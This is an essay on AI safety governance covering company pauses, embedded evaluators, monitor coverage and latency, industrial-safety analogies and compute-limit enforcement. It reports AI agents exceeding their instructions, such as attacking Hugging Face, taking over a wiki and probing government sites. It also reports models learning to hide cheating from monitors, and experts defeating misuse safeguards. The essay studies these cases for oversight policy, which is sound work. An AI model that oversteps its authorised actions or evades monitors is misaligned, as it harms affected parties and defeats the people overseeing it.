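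Companies also decide most of what outsiders can learn about these failures. OpenAI said its first set of six reports in September was not comprehensive and did not show how often its models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. It has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had chosen not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

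A developer that publishes nothing can look safer than one that publishes 19 cases. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. It wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, giving them enough access to run the models involved and search the training data.

A catastrophe might also begin differently from these smaller failures. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents and lock away the main model's weights, and both GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's instructions were easy to reverse. MIRI's case for a halt concerns systems that people could no longer shut down or correct, and no company has yet faced one. Cotra adds that the July agents made little effort to hide from people but could easily have done so if that had been their aim. A later swarm might hide much better, or a company might cover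 up what it found, so there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

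## Do operational controls hold under pressure?

Careful operation takes time and money, and a company that stops to fix a problem may fall behind its rivals. The case for careful operation depends on whether companies keep their controls under that pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back important work in 2026, but within the previous year and a half both had also loosened the written rules meant to make them hold work back.

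### What the companies held back

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold when the company published this account on August 18, and remained on hold on August 26. 80,000 Hours puts that pause at a few weeks.

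Smaller training runs went ahead, partly so that researchers could check the new safeguards before attempting the large one. OpenAI says the work delayed its frontier research at great cost, but gives no figure.

The attack was only one of the reasons. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development that played no part in the attack. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on Astra because of this policy.

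OpenAI therefore followed a burdensome rule that it had written long before it knew which model the rule would affect. It is less clear how strict the rule was, because OpenAI wrote many of the detailed security requirements in the weeks after the attack. It let work on Astra continue wherever the work met those requirements, and later released the model although testers could not tell whether it was safe.

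OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agents don't appear to have exposed any private data, so this time the company stopped over a fairly minor failure. It said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

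In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It also stopped training them in its riskier practice environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by September.

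On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks that no incident had prompted. The company would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Smaller research projects continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of another while testing continued.

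### Whether anyone can check a pause

The technology blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Outsiders can't check the timing of OpenAI's pause either. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that the company did not answer questions about when its two-week slowdown began.

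There is some outside evidence for Anthropic's delay. In its October prospectus, the company said that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the prospectus can't show whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

It is also hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors. But the rise is poor evidence that they liked it, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches points out. Anthropic had also released two new models three weeks earlier,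 so it had new products to sell during the delay.

Anthropic seems to have given up more in an earlier decision, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Holding back a model also doesn't always prevent unauthorised access. According to Tech Trenches, an outside group gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it.

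### How much time the delays buy

Along with the six-week delay, Anthropic adopted a waiting rule as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer version of this waiting period on every frontier developer.

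Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's promised delay almost too small to merit comment. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because the company would keep working with its older models in the meantime.

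Two models of the effect support that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

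The six-week delay does even less by this measure. In Lifland's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the big training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

If the delays are worthwhile, it is mainly because of the work staff do during them. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It has also built restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal. A company that moves its best engineers off capability work makes a real sacrifice, however long the delay lasts. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary.

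### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. In a summary quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics objected at the time, and 80,000 Hours treats the clause as permission to cut corners whenever another developer does.

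The full text is stricter. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is.

OpenAI may not need strong safeguards to stay more protective than a careless rival. If its filters stopped 99 in every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 51 and still meet the last condition. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. Under the framework, its leadership makes the final decision, although the board can reverse it.

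The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict filters at OpenAI mostly send them elsewhere. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a careless rival doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test. Relaxing the controls on those agents would add to the danger the rival already poses.

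Anthropic has made a similar retreat. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July and now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

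Nine months after abandoning the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Its written rules were therefore a poor guide to what it would do. This time it was more careful than they required, but next time it could be less careful, and a regulator or a rival can't plan around a decision that depends on who is in charge at the time.

Competitive pressure is likely to grow. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. 80,000 Hours points out that once a competitor's AI can do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies could do several months' worth of research during that pause. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Holding back would then put a company furthest behind at the stage when a mistake could do the most harm.

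The American government has not offered to share that cost. After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to make a company's promises verifiable is to give outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

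OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's staff can follow a decision as the company makes it, instead of reading a polished account months later, and learn which teams cut corners. However, a bank can't send its examiners away, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in. Its main power is to publish its findings, which bank examiners generally cannot do because theirs are confidential.

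That power depends on the terms of access. Mowshowitz praises both companies' commitments but thinks they have not entirely held up in practice. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, so evaluators don't see everything an employee would. In METR's autumn review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

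Embedded evaluators could still settle some of the disputes about the voluntary delays. Tech Trenches complains that nobody seems to check the 14-day rule or record which jobs use a new model. An evaluator with access to the computing logs could do both, and could also look up when a training run was scheduled and when it began. No law requires either company to allow this, and either could end the arrangement if a report became embarrassing. Amodei wants legislation to require such access.

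### What safeguards achieve when they are on

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that read both a user's requests and the model's answers. The researchers generated 10,000 prompts designed to get dangerous information out of a Claude model. The filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They caused only a slight increase in refusals of harmless requests, but raised the cost of running the model by about 24 percent.

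Machine-written prompts may be easier to block than those of a determined person, so Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model in February 2025. Over about a week, 339 people took part, and four completed all eight levels of the challenge.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared how long its own experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. They still eventually defeated the safeguards on every system they tested. Such safeguards can deter amateurs and give the company time to notice a skilled attacker, but they can't guarantee that nobody gets through.

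The best figure for agents that misbehave without a malicious user comes from OpenAI, which found that the software and instructions around ChatGPT could cut its model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That still leaves many failures if the company runs enough agents. If one run in ten would go wrong without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1,000 failures in a million runs.

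All these results describe safeguards that somebody has switched on. In practice, protection also depends on how much of the company's activity they cover:

share of bad runs missed = (1 − coverage) + coverage × (1 − success rate)

Take a monitor that catches 99 percent of bad runs but watches only 80 percent of them:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8 percent

A better monitor that catches 99.9 percent in the runs it covers would hardly help, because it would still miss 20.1 percent overall. Extending the original monitor to 99 percent of runs would cut that to about 2 percent. OpenAI had this gap in July, when its monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack. It has since widened its monitoring to cover models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in training or evaluations, and every use of Astra with tools.

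Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Taking up to an hour is quick by human standards, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged nearly 300 actions an hour.

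The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers, and the company has to pay this for as long as the models run. Keeping it up takes more discipline than a six-week delay, which is a single expense that the company can announce. A manager who needs more compute could quietly narrow the coverage, and nobody outside would notice unless an evaluator was looking at the logs.

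### When faults arrive faster than repairs

AI has become very good at finding software flaws, and people have struggled to keep up with the repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's programs. In a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the programs' maintainers. The fixed ones make up about 4 percent of the total.

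Maintainers didn't necessarily ignore the other 96 percent. Some reports were probably recent, and a ledger can lag behind the work. But maintainers of free software are often volunteers, and they don't have more time to deal with reports when an AI system sends them hundreds.

Suppose a team receives 100 valid fault reports a week and fixes 40. After a year, it has a backlog of more than 3,100 faults. Even if it doubles its speed, it still falls behind by 20 a week. Repairing the most dangerous faults first helps a great deal, but the list of known, unrepaired faults keeps growing, and that list would be valuable to a thief.

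Anthropic has done much better with its own systems, where Mathur reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It owns that software, pays the people who repair it and can order them to drop other work. The figure comes from Anthropic and leaves out how many issues remain, but the contrast suggests that repair can keep pace with discovery where one organisation controls both. Much of the software that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on has no such owner. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to make society more resilient depends on people repairing that software as well.

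The same imbalance can arise inside an AI company when monitors raise more alarms than employees can review. Reuters reported that before the July attack, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and employees struggled to keep up with the data. More monitors would have given the same people more alerts to read. OpenAI's solution is to automate more of the response. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for the most severe problems. That could remove the bottleneck, provided the defending models are reliable.

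### Discipline and stronger models

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. OpenAI officials have acknowledged to reporters that it is uncertain how well they can rely on reading a model's written reasoning, one of their main safeguards. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity may make up for some of the loss, but nobody has shown that they will keep improving as fast as the models.

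Operational controls could weaken even if a company has the money and will to maintain them. It might pay for full monitoring, keep its evaluators and obey its own waiting rule, yet still have less control over next year's model than over this year's. The same procedures would be less likely to raise an alarm, so even a careful company might not know when to stop.

This is the strongest reason to limit how capable models become as well as how companies use them. Holding models near a level that people can still monitor would give researchers time to build better monitors, and maintainers time to work through their repairs. Amodei would tie the limit to whether a company's safeguards have kept up. Lifland prefers to cap the compute companies spend on AI research, and thinks disputes over whether a particular model is too risky are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.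 A compute cap doesn't require anyone to settle those disputes, so it could keep working even after tests stop producing clear results. But developers can make models more capable without using more compute, so a cap set near today's level might slow the loss of oversight without stopping it.

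## What other hazardous industries show

Companies have run powerful AI agents for only a few years, which is too short to show whether careful operation lasts or whether limiting compute would work better. Both sides therefore draw evidence from older industries, which have decades of records. People who favour careful operation usually cite airlines and American nuclear plants, while those who favour limits cite chemical engineering and the controls on uranium and plutonium.

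### Airlines

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. The already low rate fell by more than a third in about a decade. The number of deaths varies a good deal from year to year. In 2025, eight fatal accidents killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average.

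Airlines use many of the same controls that careful operators would apply to AI agents. Mechanics inspect each aircraft after set amounts of flying and replace some parts before they wear out. The crew may fly with a broken item only if it is on an approved list, which also sets how soon the airline must fix it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause of a crash but cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to issue them. Ansari considers this separation of operators, regulators and investigators essential, because without it companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

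Aircraft have also improved, so discipline can't explain all of the gain in safety. Comparing airlines gives some idea of how much it contributes. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights, while North Asian airlines' jets had 0.14. Most of the world's jets come from the same few manufacturers, so maintenance, training and airports probably explain much of the gap. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, though a well-funded airline may be both safer and more likely to seek an audit.

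### American reactors after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but in response the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed at least two inspectors at every site and made plants report serious events immediately. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that significant events, such as a shutdown with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from more than 500 a year to about 50. These figures start six years after the accident and come from the agency responsible for the improvement, but the fall is too large to dismiss. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 85 of 94 reactors were in the top safety category in 2024, and that results improved again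 in 2025.

Plant owners also began to police each other. They had realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all, which made them "hostages of each other", a phrase that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes from a history of the period. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches crews handle simulated emergencies, scores the plant from 1 to 5 and reports to the owner's chief executive. INPO holds plants to a higher standard than the legal requirements the NRC enforces. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote, puts INPO's budget at about $110 million a year and estimates that the industry would lend it 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

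INPO keeps its scores confidential but shares its reports with the industry's joint insurer. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the scores affect insurance premiums, pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown, and some members challenged INPO during its first five years. In a presentation at CISAC, a Stanford research centre, former INPO head James Ellis attributed its success partly to the attention of chief executives and its independence from members and regulators. INPO has still needed the regulator's power. It once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC, which can revoke a licence.

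AI companies also depend on each other's safety, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that the AI companies' main joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

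Inspectors can also miss a serious fault at a plant that looks well run. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining. The leak had gone on for years, and the NRC had recently let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese companies and regulators followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge", according to research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

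Even an excellent record says little about very rare disasters. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, which amounts to roughly 4,700 reactor-years of operation. A standard statistical rule holds that after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n:

3 ÷ 4,700 ≈ 1 in 1,600 per reactor-year

With about 100 reactors, that would still allow a meltdown every 16 years. Engineers believe the true risk is much lower because they can calculate how each pump and valve might fail, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI agent.

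### Removing the hazard

In June 1974, a badly designed temporary pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. It released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour, and the explosion killed 28 people, according to NSPE, an American engineers' society. A better pipe would have prevented the accident. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz also concluded from the accident that plants should hold less flammable liquid.

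Kletz sums up the principle in *Inherently Safer Plants* as "what you don't have, can't leak". Ten years after Flixborough, a leak of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Kletz points out that stocks like the one that leaked were convenient but not essential, and that many companies cut theirs drastically after the disaster. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, describe four ways to apply the principle. Designers can substitute a safer chemical, keep less of the dangerous one, dilute or cool it, or simplify the plant so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes.

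Workplace safety uses a similar ranking, called the hierarchy of controls. Procedures rank near the bottom because they work only if people follow them every day. The table applies this ranking to AI agents.

| Control, most effective first | In a workshop | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop doing the dangerous job | Don't train the model, or don't give an agent the task |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Use a weaker or more specialised model |
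| Engineering controls | Put a guard on the saw | Cut off internet access, or have the bank enforce a payment limit |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and set rules | Have staff review alarms and approve risky actions |
| Protective equipment | Wear goggles | Help possible victims secure their own systems |

This ranking supports limits on what AI agents can do as well as limits on compute. A company that never lets an agent make payments eliminates the hazard of harmful payments, whatever the size of the model. Several operational controls also rank above procedures. A payment limit, for example, works even when no one is supervising the agent. OpenAI's staff followed a procedure when they reviewed the alarm of June 27, and they let the test continue.

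The comparison with chemicals is weakest where it treats compute as the hazard. A plant that holds a tenth as much cyclohexane can release at most a tenth as much. Cutting a model's training compute to a tenth does not guarantee a similar reduction in the harm it could do, because better methods can make up the difference.

Kletz calls inherently safer designs "aims, not panaceas". Removing one hazard can create another. For example, Murphy and Ackroyd note that a solvent with a lower boiling point can help prevent a runaway reaction but catches fire more easily. Kaplan makes a similar argument about AI when he warns that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning. Added protection can also prevent a disaster while the hazard remains. In 2008, a vessel burst at an insecticide plant in West Virginia and killed two people. A shield and water cannons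 protected a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate.

Chemical companies were slow to adopt safer designs even when those designs could save money. Kletz describes a rotating device called Higee that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Few companies bought it, partly because managers feared unforeseen delays. If companies hesitated to remove a hazard when doing so was cheaper, AI developers are unlikely to give up their largest training runs unless a law requires it.

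### Controls on nuclear material

Governments limit the physical inputs to nuclear weapons, uranium and plutonium, and use separate rules to keep power plants safe. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count both materials to check that nobody diverts them to weapons. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The controls have probably slowed the spread of weapons considerably, though alliances and diplomacy also helped, and North Korea built a bomb after leaving the treaty meant to prevent it.

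Nuclear power is the closest precedent for combining a compute limit with careful operation, and it shows that the two kinds of control can coexist for decades. Nuclear power needs both because tracking plutonium guards against its use in bombs, while careful plant operation guards against meltdowns. With AI, a compute limit and operational controls would often guard against the same failure, such as a capable agent escaping from a test, so the nuclear precedent doesn't show that AI needs both.

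*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat chips as the equivalent of uranium because both are physical and hard to make. But chips give off no radiation that a detector could find, and nuclear technology has no close equivalent to publishing a model's weights. The political conditions behind nuclear agreements may be harder to reproduce than the inspections. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in 1946 because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

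The amount of plutonium in a bomb also stays fairly stable, so inspectors can use the same figure for decades. Suppose instead that it fell by two-thirds every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may do. After ten years, the IAEA's 8 kilograms would become:

8,000 grams ÷ 3^10 ≈ 0.14 grams

Inspectors would then have to account for specks of plutonium in every laboratory. Anyone enforcing a fixed compute limit faces this problem, which nuclear inspectors have never had to solve.

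### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex (their parts interact in ways nobody planned) and tightly coupled (a fault spreads before anyone can step in). At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make such systems more dangerous by adding parts that interact. He wanted to abandon nuclear power but keep air travel and chemical plants and try to improve them.

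Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous systems with very few failures. These included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt a landing. Crews train constantly, treat small errors as warnings, and let the person who knows most about a problem take charge regardless of rank. The Berkeley group never suggested that this was cheap or that every organisation could do it.

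In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota raised the alarm after seeing a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but the dispute is hard to settle because both theories can explain this record. Reliability researchers can credit skill, while Perrow could credit luck and say that an accident had not happened yet. If an accident did happen, reliability researchers could say the organisation was not reliable enough.

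Still, the theories predict different things for AI agents. If Perrow is right, even developers that follow their own rules will have serious accidents, because small faults will combine across shared software and new monitoring programs will sometimes introduce more faults. If the Berkeley researchers are right, developers with similar models will have very different safety records, with the best at companies that report near misses, practise shutdowns and let junior engineers stop a test.

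The attack on Hugging Face fits both theories. The agents' message board was the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow describes, but a high-reliability organisation would have passed on what some staff already knew about it. Developers that have since corrected such lapses will provide a better test. If they keep having serious accidents of new kinds, Perrow's case will be stronger.

Perrow's theory only partly supports a compute cap, because thousands of small agents that share tools and messages can be as complex and fast as a few large ones. The more direct remedies are to connect fewer agents, slow down their actions and keep them away from systems where one failure could be catastrophic.

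### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus and decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new version's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

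Boeing's MCAS software relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA did not fully reflect the change. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

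AI companies face similar competition with far weaker outside checks. Boeing's regulator had decades of experience and the power to ground aircraft, yet commercial pressure still shaped what that regulator learned. The power to ground aircraft still proved valuable, because governments around the world used it on the 737 MAX after the second crash, for 20 months in the United States. METR's staff inside Anthropic can publish a warning but cannot take a model out of service.

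Government inspectors can also fall behind for more mundane reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated itself red on completing its routine reactor inspections in 2025 because a government shutdown had interrupted them (NRC 2026).

### Faults that respond to inspection

Looking for faults in an AI model can make them harder to find, which doesn't happen when mechanics check a wing for cracks. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. Airlines get safer by finding and correcting faults, but an AI developer that does the same may be left with the faults that are best hidden. Aviation has a similar problem only when people interfere on purpose, and its record there is much less reassuring. IATA reports that incidents of false GPS signals rose by 193 percent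 between 2023 and 2025.

Investigators also have less evidence when an AI agent fails than when an aircraft does. Aircraft carry flight recorders, whereas public databases of AI incidents usually lack the agent's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what agents do and give them to investigators on request. Investigators also need to finish their reports, and even in aviation, governments completed only 63 percent of those they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023.

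Airlines have learned from crashes that each killed hundreds of people at most and left everyone else able to fix the problem. Nobody could fix a permanent loss of control over AI, which is why the AI Futures Project wants assessors to judge risks in advance. Airlines are a better comparison if smaller AI failures come first and companies act on them, as American plant owners did after an accident that killed nobody.

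Companies and governments would also have to act faster than the nuclear industry did. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, the NRC began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. Reactors changed little in those five years, but AI has changed faster, and ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. If an AI regulator took as long, companies would have replaced their agents several times before the rules for them were written, unless a compute limit or a waiting rule had slowed the companies down.

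## Can compute limits be enforced, and whom do they miss?

A compute limit gains time only if companies and countries obey it, and some of them will have strong reasons to cheat. Inspectors have to find existing chips, track new ones, and make sure nobody uses any for a forbidden training run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower.

### Finding the chips

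New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could use a register to record each chip from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors lost track of the chips, governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

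Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but that its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, which might leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellite photographs can reveal a large site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.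 Electricity records are of limited help, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

A site just too small for satellites to pick out could still hold ten thousand H100s, which would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, in about ten months. Inspectors would therefore need sales records, informers and intelligence agencies as well as satellite images.

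Larger violations are easier to catch. A secret site with 100,000 chips needs more power, and more staff and suppliers who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult to conceal, though they cannot rule it out. Cheats who stay small to avoid discovery make slower progress, and governments could set the limits so that they would need years to build anything dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

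Chips can also help reveal their own location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method in which a chip answers coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia has already built software that could show which country a chip is working in, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, but opposes a bill that would require such checks.

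Military sites are as much a political problem as a technical one. A government that has declared all its chips still has to convince its rivals that none are hidden on an army base. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but doubts that today's leaders would agree to the same for AI unless they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe.

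### Checking what the chips are doing

After inspectors find a data centre, they have to determine what it is computing. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to working. Most of the measures available now suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, while several that a treaty would need most are still at the research stage. The table combines these ratings with the inspection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

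| What inspectors want to know | Available now | Unbuilt or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Is this cluster training a model? | Power and network measurements, which identify training with about 95 percent accuracy if the operator cooperates | A method that works when the operator disguises the job |
| How much compute did the run use? | Cloud billing records and the developer's own figures | Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips |
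| Did the run follow the rules? | Visits by inspectors | Cryptographic proof of how the developer trained the model |
| Can anyone stop it? | Closing a cloud account or cutting the power | Chips that stop working unless regulators renew their licence |

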